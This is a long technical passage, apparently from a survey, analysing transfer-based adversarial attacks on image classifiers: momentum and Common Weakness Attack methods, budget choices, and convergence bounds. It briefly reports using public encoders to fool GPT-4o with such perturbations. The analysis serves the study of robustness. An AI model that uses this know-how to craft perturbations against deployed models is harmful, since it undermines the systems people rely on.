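| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Change in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −0.25 | |
| Surrogate's weights | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| White-box step | −ε | +ε | −ε | +ε | −3.75ε |
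| Surrogate's step | −ε | −ε | −ε | +ε | −1.75ε |

With ε = 8/255, the white-box step lowers the target's score by about 0.118, and the surrogate's step lowers it by about 0.055, or 47% as much, even though the two steps differ at only one pixel in four. An attacker watching only the surrogate would not notice the weaker effect on the target, because the surrogate's score falls by 3.2ε, or about 0.10.

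Each wrong sign shrinks the drop in the target's score by 2ε times the size of the target's weight on that pixel, because the perturbation raises the score instead of lowering it by the same amount. A mistake on pixel 4 would have shrunk the drop by only 0.5ε, but one on pixel 3 would have shrunk it by 4ε, enough to slightly raise the target's score. To match the white-box effect with this surrogate, the attacker would need a budget of about 17/255.

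These two models are much more alike than most pairs of real networks. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On images made with a momentum attack, Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.024 between the gradients of their surrogates and their targets. That is small but larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.003 of zero.

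### One step, many steps and momentum

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes the full step at once:

$$x = x_{\text{nat}} - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x_{\text{nat}})\big)$$

This is the exact solution for a linear model, but a deep network's gradient changes during the step, so the direction that looked best at the original image may be a poor one by the end.

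Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t))\big)$$

The clip operation moves any pixel value outside the budget to the budget's nearest edge, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. If a pixel starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 3, three steps down would take it to 91, so clipping returns it to 92. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel up to 95. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Without the random start, the method is often called the basic iterative method (BIM) or I-FGSM.

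Dong and colleagues' momentum method, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu \, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

The total m starts at zero. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, stops steps with large gradients from dominating it. The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, a common choice, every past step counts equally. Here is how one pixel might move if its scaled gradient took the values in the second column:

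| Step | Gradient | Move without momentum | Running total (μ = 1) | Move with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | down | 3 | down |
| 2 | −1 | up | 2 | down |
| 3 | 2 | down | 4 | down |
| 4 | −1 | up | 3 | down |

Without momentum the pixel ends where it started. With momentum it moves steadily in the direction that the larger gradients favoured.

### Convergence on the target and overfitting on the surrogates

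A white-box evaluator wants to know whether any image within the budget fools the target, and can check each candidate on the target itself. Evaluators usually run PGD until the loss levels off, restart it from several random points, and count a success if any run fools the target. Extra restarts can raise the measured success rate but not lower it. Stopping early or picking a bad step size will make the target look more robust than it is, which is one reason many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning.

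A transfer attacker can run the same procedure on the surrogates, but some of the extra progress will come from exploiting quirks of those models. Picking the restart with the lowest average loss across the surrogates also favours images that exploit them. The attacker cannot check which images work on the target, so a method that reaches a slightly worse surrogate loss may be the better attack.

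Chen and colleagues' main test shows how this works in practice. They made untargeted attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255, using six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary classifiers, 8 adversarially trained ones and 7 with other defences, most of which clean up or randomise the image before classifying it. The iterative attacks took ten steps, and all the attacks in the table averaged the surrogates' logits. These are average success rates for each group of targets, calculated from the published results for each model:

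| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 36% | 56% |
| BIM | 70% | 30% | 89% |
| MI-FGSM | 82% | 37% | 87% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding (DI) | 86% | 41% | 88% |
| MI-FGSM with shifted copies (TI) | 72% | 45% | 86% |
| MI-FGSM with gradients from nearby points (VMI) | 91% | 48% | 95% |

BIM fooled close relatives of the surrogates far more often than FGSM did. It fooled ResNet-152 on 96.0% of images, against 54.5% for FGSM. But FGSM did better on all eight adversarially trained targets and on four of the ordinary ones, including AlexNet (76.4% against 54.9%). BIM overfitting to the surrogates would explain this pattern, but FGSM's advantage on those targets may also come partly from making a larger change overall. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16/255, while pixels that change direction during an iterative attack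 can end up with smaller changes.

The success rates against adversarially trained targets are misleadingly high because they seem to include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, BIM succeeded on 38.6% of images at ε = 4/255 and 41.0% at 16/255. Quadrupling the budget added only 2.4 percentage points, so most of those successes were probably ordinary misclassifications. The differences between attacks are more informative than the success rates.

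Some methods, such as DI and TI, change the input during the attack. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation must work on many versions of it. TI aims for the same effect with small shifts of the image. It approximates the average gradient over shifted copies by blurring a single gradient, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. Other methods rescale the brightness, mix in a little of an image from another class, or alter the image's frequencies. These changes do not always help. In Chen and colleagues' test, TI did better than plain momentum against adversarially trained targets but worse against ordinary ones.

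The starting point can matter too. White-box evaluations usually choose it at random, but Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) optimise it in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. They run a short attack on the surrogate, measure how well the resulting perturbation works on a second model, and use that measurement to adjust the starting perturbation. During the short attack they also retrain the surrogate slightly to resist the perturbation, in the hope that perturbations that still work will be less specific to one network. They then run an ordinary attack from the learned starting point.

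They report a 26.2% gain in success rate on ImageNet, averaged over 16 attacks and 10 targets. Some of this gain may come from using a second surrogate. The attacks used a ResNet-50, the second model was an Inception v3, and two of the ten targets were adversarially trained versions of Inception v3.

### Choosing ε

Four budgets are common in this literature:

| ε | Share of the pixel range | Example of its use |
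|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.8% | untargeted attacks with up to 64 surrogates |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | standard test of adversarially trained ImageNet models |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | targeted attacks with up to 64 surrogates |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | most comparisons of transfer methods |

The first and third rows are from Liu and colleagues (2024), who needed the smaller budget to keep untargeted attacks from succeeding nearly every time. They raised the budget to 16/255 for attacks meant to be practical, following earlier work.

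Transfer studies often use the largest budget because their attacks use it inefficiently. In the four-pixel example, the attacker needed slightly more than twice the budget to do as well as a white-box attacker. With a small ε, many transfer attacks would hardly work, and the differences between them would mostly be noise. Using 16/255 also makes new results comparable with Dong and colleagues' original ones.

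The choice of ε strongly affects the results. In Chen and colleagues' test, MI-FGSM fooled ordinary targets on 52% of images at 4/255 and 82% at 16/255. When Liu and colleagues (2024) used 12 public image encoders to attack GPT-4o, raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the average success rate over five chosen classes from 47% to 86%. A success rate is therefore almost meaningless without its ε, and results at 16/255 are weak evidence about a defence designed for 4/255.

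At the other extreme, a budget of 16/255 can be too large. The best untargeted attacks now fool most ordinary classifiers on over 95% of images at that budget, so their success rates differ little. Evaluators should ideally report several budgets, including one at which the attacks succeed on only some images.

The L-infinity budget doesn't measure how visible a change is. Changing one colour value by 16/255 uses the same budget as changing all 150,528 values in the image by that much, although the L2 length of the change is about 0.06 in the first case and 24 in the second. Visibility also depends on the pattern of the change and on the image. Making a whole photograph 16/255 brighter would probably bother nobody, while adding and subtracting 16/255 in a fine pattern could be quite obvious across a clear sky but hard to see in grass.

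Liu and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by asking GPT-4 to judge the altered images and counting an attack as a failure if the image looked badly corrupted. They also argue that when ε is about 16/255 or more, the original photograph hardly matters and the attack becomes a way of generating a picture of the chosen class. That is an exaggeration if they mean what people see, since most photographs are still easy to recognise after a 6% change per pixel. But a perturbation that resembles the chosen class, such as a faint bird in the background, may be easier to notice than random noise with the same ε. An evaluation that claims its perturbations are imperceptible should show examples and preferably test them on people.

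### When the surrogates' gradients conflict

Adding surrogates can correct the sign errors of any one of them. Suppose the attacker in the four-pixel example also has a surrogate with weights (0.6, −1.4, 0.5, 0.3), which has the right sign for pixel 2 but the wrong one for pixel 4. The average of the two surrogates' weights is (0.5, −0.3, 1.0, −0.1), which matches the target's sign on every pixel, so the attack achieves the full 3.75ε. This works only because the sign errors are on different pixels and the wrong weights are smaller in magnitude than the correct ones they are averaged with. If the new surrogate's weight on pixel 2 were −0.7, the average would be 0.05, which still has the wrong sign.

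With many surrogates, most of each gradient cancels. If T gradients all have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between different ones is c, then

$$\left\| \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i \right\|^2 = \frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right) c$$

The average of 30 perpendicular unit gradients has a length of 0.18. If each pair instead has a cosine similarity of c = 0.024, the value Chen and colleagues found between surrogates and targets, the length is 0.24, and it stays above 0.15 however many surrogates the attacker adds.

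Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the averaged gradient after ten steps of MI-FGSM, using between 1 and 30 surrogates. It shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates grew, and they concluded that conflict between the gradients had stopped the optimisation. They suggest that the gradients of ordinary models mostly point in random directions.

A small average gradient may be harmless. MI-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a shorter gradient does not by itself produce a smaller step. A value near zero could also mean that the attack has converged, because the surrogates' gradients cancel exactly wherever the surrogates' average loss has a minimum inside the budget. The success rates are better evidence of a problem. MI-FGSM fell below the logarithmic trend, while SVRE and the Common Weakness Attack, both designed to reconcile the surrogates' gradients, followed it. SVRE does this by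 reducing the variance of the gradients.

### The Common Weakness Attack

The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) is Chen and colleagues' own method. They start from the population objective and approximate each model's loss near its closest local minimum. Call that minimum p_i for model f_i, and let H_i be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so the first-order term disappears and the objective becomes approximately

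$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \ell(f_i(p_i)) + \tfrac{1}{2} (x - p_i)^{\top} H_i (x - p_i) \right]$$

The term outside the quadratic is each model's loss at its own best nearby image. Chen and colleagues do not optimise this term, citing results that local minima in neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. Those results are about training weights, and it is not obvious that they apply to perturbing an image. The untargeted loss also has no lower limit, and the best image within a budget will often be at the edge of that budget, where the gradient is not zero. The argument is better read as motivation for the method than as a proof that it works.

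For the quadratic part they derive an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - p_i)^{\top} H_i (x - p_i)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big] \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

Here ‖H_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm of H_i, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound suggests looking for an image where the models' losses are flat and that is close to every model's own minimum. They call an image with both properties a common weakness.

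To split the expectation into a product, Chen and colleagues assume that the sharpness of a model's loss has zero covariance with the distance to its minimum, on the grounds that one describes the shape of the loss and the other its position. (Strictly, the proof needs this for the squared distance.) The bound can fail without this assumption. For example, if one model has sharpness 1 and squared distance 1, and another has sharpness 9 and squared distance 9, the average of the products is 41 but the product of the averages is 25, so the bound fails. If the distances are swapped, the average of the products is 9 and the bound holds. The assumption is therefore harmless unless models with sharper losses also tend to have more distant minima, which could plausibly happen with a hard-to-fool surrogate that has an unusual architecture.

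CWA looks for flat regions of the loss by adapting sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training networks. At each iteration it first takes a small sign step (about 1/255 in the main test) that raises the surrogates' loss. It then computes the gradient at the new point and uses it to lower the loss. An image whose loss stays low even after the first step cannot depend on a narrow minimum.

The distance to each model's minimum is harder to reduce because the attacker doesn't know where the minima are. Chen and colleagues show that, at a minimum of the surrogate average, the mean squared distance is at most

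$$-\frac{2M}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

where g_i is the gradient of surrogate i and M is the largest squared norm of an inverse Hessian. Raising the dot products between the surrogates' gradients therefore lowers the bound.

CWA updates the image using one surrogate at a time instead of averaging their gradients. It takes a step using the first surrogate's gradient, computes the second surrogate's gradient at the new image, takes another step, and so on. The total movement gives the direction for the real update. If the inner steps are small, a Taylor expansion shows that this movement contains an extra term that makes the surrogates' gradients more alike. CWA also scales each gradient to the same length, so the update encourages a higher cosine similarity between the gradients rather than a higher dot product.

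The theory fits the algorithm rather loosely. The two aims conflict, because a flatter loss has a smaller Hessian and so a larger inverse, which raises M and weakens the bound on distance. The proof also assumes small inner steps, but those in the experiments don't look small. Chen and colleagues give their size as 50. If this is on the same 0 to 1 scale as their other step sizes, each step is longer than the distance between opposite corners of the budget (about 49), so clipping would cut every inner step short and the proof would not apply.

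A simpler explanation for the method's success is that scaling the gradients gives every surrogate equal influence. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues averaged the losses of two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and got an adversarial pattern that looked much like the one made on YOLOv5 alone, while CWA's pattern looked different from both.

### How CWA did on the 31 targets

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, always combined with momentum. The success rates below are averages for the same targets and surrogates as before, with ε = 16/255:

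| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 82% | 37% | 87% |
| With the flatness step | 88% | 43% | 94% |
| With the surrogates visited in turn | 96% | 75% | 97% |
| With both (CWA) | 96% | 75% | 96% |
| CWA with frequency changes (SSA-CWA) | 97% | 70% | 97% |

CWA doubled the success rate against adversarially trained targets. It computes twice as many gradients per iteration as MI-FGSM, but the extra computation does not explain the result, since CWA still beat the other methods with half the iterations.

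The improvement depended almost entirely on the two adversarially trained surrogates. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with only the four ordinary ResNets, CWA's success rate against adversarially trained targets averaged 37%, compared with 35% for MI-FGSM. Against ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer, CWA had raised the success rate from 59% to 90% with all six surrogates, but with only the ResNets it lowered the rate from 53% to 47%. Chen and colleagues argue that CWA lets one relevant surrogate influence the result when the others would outweigh it in a plain average. Both comparisons support this, so an attacker with no relevant surrogate should expect little benefit from CWA.

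Adding frequency changes helped when all the surrogates were ResNets, but not as much as Chen and colleagues imply. With these surrogates, SSA-CWA averaged 45% against the adversarially trained targets, while the same frequency changes without CWA averaged 49%.

CWA's results also depend on the budget. At ε = 4/255, with all six surrogates, its average success rate against the adversarially trained targets fell from 75% to 36%, and some of that 36% must be errors the models would make without an attack. Its advantage over MI-FGSM on ordinary targets fell from 14 points to 7, and it did worse than MI-FGSM on three of the more modern designs (ConvNeXt, Swin and MaxViT).

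Success rates against the other defences are high, including 93% against DiffPure, or 97.5% with frequency changes. However, six of these seven defended models use a ResNet-50, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was among the surrogates. If the weights were the same, the attacker had white-box access to everything except the defence. The seventh, HGD, protects a network with a different design, and CWA raised the success rate on it from 76% to 96%. Against NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, adding CWA to VMI lowered the success rate from 89.0% to 33.1%.

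Chen and colleagues describe momentum as essential to all these methods. Without it, CWA's average fell from 96% to 85% on ordinary targets but rose slightly, to 77%, on adversarially trained targets.

### Whether flatness explains transfer

Adding the flatness step to momentum improved the averages by about six points in each group of targets, but adding it to the sequential steps changed them by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues also plotted the loss of four adversarially trained targets around the finished images and found it much flatter for CWA than for MI-FGSM. This shows that flatness and transfer can occur together, but CWA's images also differ from MI-FGSM's in other ways.

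Zheng and colleagues argue that a flat loss on the surrogates is not enough, because the loss on the targets also depends on the value of the surrogate loss and on how much the surrogates' weaknesses differ from the targets'. They count CWA among the methods that address only some of these factors. Chen and colleagues' tests with different surrogates are consistent with this. The flatness step added about nine points against ViT-B/16 with or without the adversarially trained surrogates, but the much larger gain from the sequential steps disappeared when those surrogates were removed.

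Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that attacks can treat a sharp region as flat. Some attacks search for images around which the loss changes little within a given radius. If that radius is too small, they can miss a steep rise just outside it. Others search for images with small gradients nearby. Zhang and colleagues argue that these attacks can settle where the loss is level locally but changes sharply close by, which they call deceptive flatness. They suggest that saturation, where the loss barely responds to its inputs, may be one cause. Their attack penalises both the largest change in loss and the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, and they report that it transferred better than six earlier methods.

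Flatness itself may not be the problem. The loss cannot change by more than the distance moved times the steepest gradient along the way, so if every gradient within some Euclidean distance of the image is small, the loss there must be nearly level. An attack's measure of flatness can be misleading only because it uses a few sample points or covers too small a neighbourhood. Better sampling or a larger radius might therefore solve much of the problem, but neither would help an attacker whose surrogates have different weaknesses from the target.

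## How closely the surrogate average tracks the average over all models

A transfer attacker minimises the surrogate average in place of the population objective. Write L(x) for the population objective and L̂(x) for the average over T surrogates. Let x* be the image within the budget that minimises L, and x̂ the one that minimises L̂. The cost of the substitution is then the excess loss

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x^*)$$

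This is never negative, since no image within the budget has a lower L than x*.

### Convergence as T grows

Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from the distribution that defines L, then as T grows, the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

An image with a single pixel shows why. Suppose the attacker's loss on model i is ½(x − a_i)², where a_i is the pixel value that works best on that model. Across the population, a_i has mean a and variance σ². The population objective has its minimum at a, and the surrogate average has its minimum at the mean of the surrogates' own values. That mean typically misses a by σ/√T. Because L is a parabola around a, the excess loss depends on the square of the miss and averages

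$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2T}$$

Going from 4 surrogates to 64 cuts the typical miss to a quarter and the excess loss to a sixteenth.

The general proof follows the same steps. At x* the population gradient is zero, so the gradient of the surrogate average there is a mean of T independent random vectors that average to zero, and its length shrinks as 1/√T. Dividing by the curvature gives the distance from x* to x̂. Let H be the Hessian of L at x*, and C the covariance matrix of the individual models' gradients there. For large T, the average excess loss is about

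$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C)}{2T}$$

The substitution is therefore costly when the models' gradients disagree strongly and L curves only gently. (The theorem as printed in the main text lacks a minus sign in two of its exponents. The proof in the appendix has them.)

The theorem assumes that x̂ approaches x* and does not specify how large T must be before the rates hold. It also applies to exact minimisers, whereas the attacks in the experiments took 40 steps on a loss that probably has many local minima.

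The measured losses don't follow a 1/T curve either. On such a curve, going from one surrogate to two would give about half of the total improvement between one and 64. In the experiments, each doubling gave roughly the same improvement, as the logarithmic fit describes. Liu and colleagues accept that the theorem is only a sign of convergence and has no direct connection with their measurements.

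### Surrogates with shared weaknesses

Liu and colleagues also concede that public ImageNet models do not strictly satisfy the independence assumption. This matters less if the target is another ImageNet classifier, because the surrogates and the target could all be independent draws from the population of ImageNet classifiers, even though they were trained on the same photographs. But when the target was trained on private data, the surrogates share peculiarities that it may lack.

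In the one-pixel example, suppose that the best values for any two surrogates have a correlation of ρ. The average squared miss is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\rho\right)$$

When the correlation between surrogates is ρ = 0.1, 64 surrogates do only about as well as nine independent ones, and no number of them does better than ten independent ones. Even a weak correlation makes the excess loss level off above zero instead of falling as 1/T.

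### Minima at the edge of the budget

The proof sets the gradients of both objectives to zero at their minima. This is correct for a minimum inside the perturbation budget, but attacks often push pixels to the edge of that budget, where the gradient is usually not zero.

The proof does have this gap, but it may not hurt the attacker. Suppose that in the one-pixel example the budget caps the pixel at a value b, somewhat below a. Then x* is b, and x̂ is also b unless the surrogates' mean falls below b. The excess loss is therefore exactly zero most of the time, and the probability that it isn't usually shrinks much faster than 1/T.

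Similarly, in a full image, pixels with a strong average gradient should settle at the correct edge once there are enough surrogates. Only the remaining pixels would still depend on which surrogates the attacker has, so the 1/T rate could still hold with a smaller constant.

### The constant D/(2T)

For the cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues estimate the excess loss to be on the order of D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. With D = 150,528 and T = 64, this is 1,176, far above the 0 to 10 they give as the usual range of the measured loss. An attacker would need more than 75,000 surrogates to bring D/(2T) below 1.

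The constant comes from setting C equal to H, so that the trace of H⁻¹C is D. This equality holds in maximum likelihood estimation because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. In a transfer attack the label is fixed and the model varies, so that argument doesn't apply and there is no reason to expect C and H to be equal. If every model in the population were identical, C would be zero and a single surrogate would give the exact answer, but D/(2T) would be unchanged.

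The figure of 1,176 is therefore a reason to discard the constant but not the 1/T rate. The correct constant depends on how much the models' gradients differ, which Liu and colleagues did not estimate.

### Transferability error

A theorem about the limit of large T is of little use to an attacker with four surrogates. Yao and colleagues instead bound the transferability error for a fixed number of surrogates. They define this error as how far an image's expected loss falls below that of the best possible image.

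Their signs are the reverse of those used here, because their attacker maximises the classifier's loss. For an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, that loss is −ℓ, so the two definitions give the same number. They also limit the L2 length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel. Their first result holds under either limit:

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x^*) \;\le\; 2 \max_x \big| L(x) - \hat{L}(x) \big|$$

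The proof needs only the fact that x̂ does at least as well as x* on the surrogates. It follows that

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x^*) \;\le\; \big[L(\hat{x}) - \hat{L}(\hat{x})\big] + \big[\hat{L}(x^*) - L(x^*)\big]$$

and neither bracket can exceed the largest gap between the two objectives. The argument works at the edge of the budget and for surrogates that are not independent. It does require an exact minimiser, so if the optimiser stops short, the attacker has to add the remaining surrogate loss to the bound.

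The three candidate images from the earlier example show how loose the bound can be. If the population consists of surrogates A and B and the target, the largest gap is about 0.85, for candidate 1, so the bound is 1.71. The actual transferability error is zero because candidate 2 scores best on both the surrogate average and the population objective, although it fools only surrogate A.

### The bound's two terms

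To bound the largest gap, Yao and colleagues borrow from the theory of how classifiers generalise, with models in place of training images. If the loss lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the transferability error is at most

$$4R_T + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma b^2}{T} \ln \frac{2^{2 + 1/\gamma}\, h_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

where α is any number above 1 and γ = α/(α − 1).

The complexity term R_T measures how easily an image can overfit the surrogates. Each surrogate gets a random plus or minus sign, and the image is chosen to maximize the signed average loss, with high loss on the plus models and low loss on the minus models. R_T is this maximum, averaged over all sign assignments. If an image can be found to fit almost any pattern of successes and failures, good results on the surrogates are weak evidence about other models.

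For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that R_T is at most proportional to BW/√T, where B is the L2 length of the image and W is the product of the layers' weight sizes. They therefore recommend using more surrogates, and simpler ones if the attack overfits.

This limit on R_T does not depend on the budget ε, so an attack with a tiny budget gets the same guarantee as one that can change the whole image. This is probably fixable. With linear surrogates, the original image contributes a fixed term that averages to zero over the random signs, so the length of the perturbation can replace the length of the image. At ε = 8/255, a perturbation of a 224 by 224 image has an L2 length of at most about 12, compared with 194 for a uniform mid-grey image.

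The second term contains the Hellinger integral h_α, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' weights with the distribution they would have if the surrogates were drawn independently. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows as they become more dependent. Accounting for dependence is an advantage over the convergence theorem, which doesn't allow for it. But an attacker with a few downloaded models can't practically calculate h_α, because it depends on all the weights that training might have produced.

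Even in the best case, the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose the surrogates are independent, the loss lies between 0 and 1, γ is close to 1 and δ is 5%. With 64 surrogates, the second term alone is about 1.2, although the transferability error cannot exceed 1. The term drops below 1 at 92 surrogates and reaches 0.1 only with more than 9,000.

The slower 1/√T rate comes from using the largest gap between the surrogate average and the population average. On any fixed image, the average loss over T independent models typically differs from the population average by an amount proportional to 1/√T. The faster 1/T rate also uses the shape of L near its minimum, where a small error in x raises L very little.

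### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues apply the earlier split of an average loss, into the loss of the mean prediction plus the variance, to the transferability error. Write f(x) for a model's prediction, f̄(x) for the mean prediction over the population, and y for the true label, which is 1 or −1. With squared error as the classifier's loss,

$$\text{transferability error} = L_{\text{best}} - \big(\bar{f}(x) - y\big)^2 - \operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

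where L_best is the highest expected squared error that any image within the budget can reach. They call the second term vulnerability and the variance diversity. Both reduce the error, which is the basis for their advice to choose strong and diverse surrogates. They prove a similar split for another loss, the KL divergence, with more than two classes.

Suppose the true label is 1 and predictions lie between −1 and 1:

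| Predictions across the population | Vulnerability | Diversity | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 1, half −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the last row every model is confidently wrong, which is the best result for the attacker, yet there is no diversity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms trade off. The advice to choose diverse surrogates has a further problem, because the variance in the formula is over the population, and the attacker's choice of surrogates affects it only through the image they produce. The dependence term in the bound is a better argument for diverse surrogates.

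To measure the two parts, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small classifiers. They used three fully connected and three convolutional designs, and trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They then ran 20 steps of MI-FGSM against these classifiers and tested the resulting images on a ResNet-18. They did this for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

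The success rate and the models' loss both rose steadily during the attack, while the variance was only about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance rose and then fell, as one would expect if the attack fools a few models early on and most of them by the end.

In a second test, they raised the number of surrogates per attack to as many as 18. The success rate rose on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, and it sometimes fell even as the success rate improved.

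The split follows from algebra, and the experiments show that nearly all the expected loss came from vulnerability. A varied set of surrogates could still help by producing an image with higher vulnerability. The second test can't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their type, because Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards. The target was also convolutional, so the later surrogates were more similar to it.

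### Targets from a different distribution

All these results become weaker if the surrogates and targets come from different distributions. In the one-pixel example, let the best values for the surrogates have mean a and those for the targets have mean b. The average excess loss on the targets is then

$$\frac{(a - b)^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2T}$$

If a and b differ by half of σ, the two parts are equal with four surrogates. With 64, the first part is 16 times the second, so adding more surrogates from the same source would hardly help.

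Yao and colleagues note that their bound can be extended to this case. Zheng and colleagues build their theory around it, writing the expected loss on the targets as the expected loss on the surrogates plus a transferability gap. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that this gap is at most the largest difference between the two expected losses among images that work well enough on the surrogates. This bound is tighter because it ignores differences on the other images, which the attack would never choose.

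An attacker without the targets cannot measure this difference, so the result mostly makes clear what the attacker is assuming.

Their full bound also includes a penalty for sharp minima and a sampling term that grows with the number of pixel values. With 64 surrogates, the sampling term is about 20 if the neighbourhood used to measure sharpness has a radius numerically equal to the budget, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. A wider neighbourhood would shrink this term but could increase the sharpness penalty.

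### Gradient alignment with one target

An attacker with a single target in mind can set the population aside and ask how one surrogate's gradient affects one target. Write g_s and g_t for the gradients of the attacker's loss on the surrogate and the target. If the attacker moves the image a short distance r against g_s, the target's loss changes by about

$$-r \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

A transfer attacker gets a fraction of the white-box effect equal to the cosine between its gradient and the white-box attacker's, which is 1 for the white-box attacker itself. Under an L-infinity budget, the step uses only the signs of the gradient, so the fraction differs from the cosine. In the four-pixel example, the fraction was 47% and the cosine was 0.60.

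Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used a linear approximation of this kind to identify three factors that affect transfer. The size of the target's input gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient both appear in the formula. The third factor is the variance of the surrogate's loss landscape, meaning how much the landscape changes with the training sample. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small dips that exist only because of its particular training examples, and an attack that ends in one may fail even on the same type of classifier trained on other data.

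The experiments covered handwritten digits, photographs of faces and Android malware, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Targets with larger input gradients were easier to fool, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, and less complex models usually made better surrogates. An evaluator who owns the target can calculate gradient size and alignment directly, which could help explain why one surrogate worked and another didn't.

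Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned alignment into a guarantee. Their aim was defensive, since they wanted to train a group of models that attacks would not transfer between. They prove a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack fools both the surrogate and the target. Let S be the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and labels. Suppose the attack always works on the surrogate and both models classify every unaltered image correctly. If one of the bound's constants is close to zero, as Yang and colleagues argue it is, the guaranteed probability is at most about

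$$1 - \sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

The square root is the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1. The guarantee is above zero only if S exceeds 0.5, and even when S is 0.60, it is at most 11%. Chen and colleagues' surrogates and targets had an average cosine of 0.024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for models like theirs. Attacks still often transferred between them.

Low alignment does not rule out transfer either. Yang and colleagues point out that two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries very close together. The linear approximation does not capture this because the target's gradient can change direction as the image changes. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length r that is initially perpendicular to it can still lower the target's loss by up to βr²/2. Their proof that transfer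 is low therefore covers only models that have perpendicular gradients and are also smooth, meaning that β is small.

### What averaging can do for one target

The pairwise formula also shows how much a larger surrogate set can help against one target. Suppose all the gradients have length 1, and every pair of models, including each surrogate and the target, has a cosine of c. The cosine between the averaged surrogate gradient and the target's gradient is then

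$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)c}}$$

With c = 0.024, this gives:

| Surrogates | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.046 |
| 16 | 0.082 |
| 64 | 0.121 |
| No limit | 0.155 |

Averaging 64 surrogates makes the cosine between the attack's direction and the target's gradient about five times as large, because the surrogates' individual differences partly cancel. But even an attacker who knew the exact gradient of the population objective would reach a cosine of only √c, or 0.155. The rest of the target's gradient is specific to that target, so no average over other models contains it, but a white-box attacker can use all of it.

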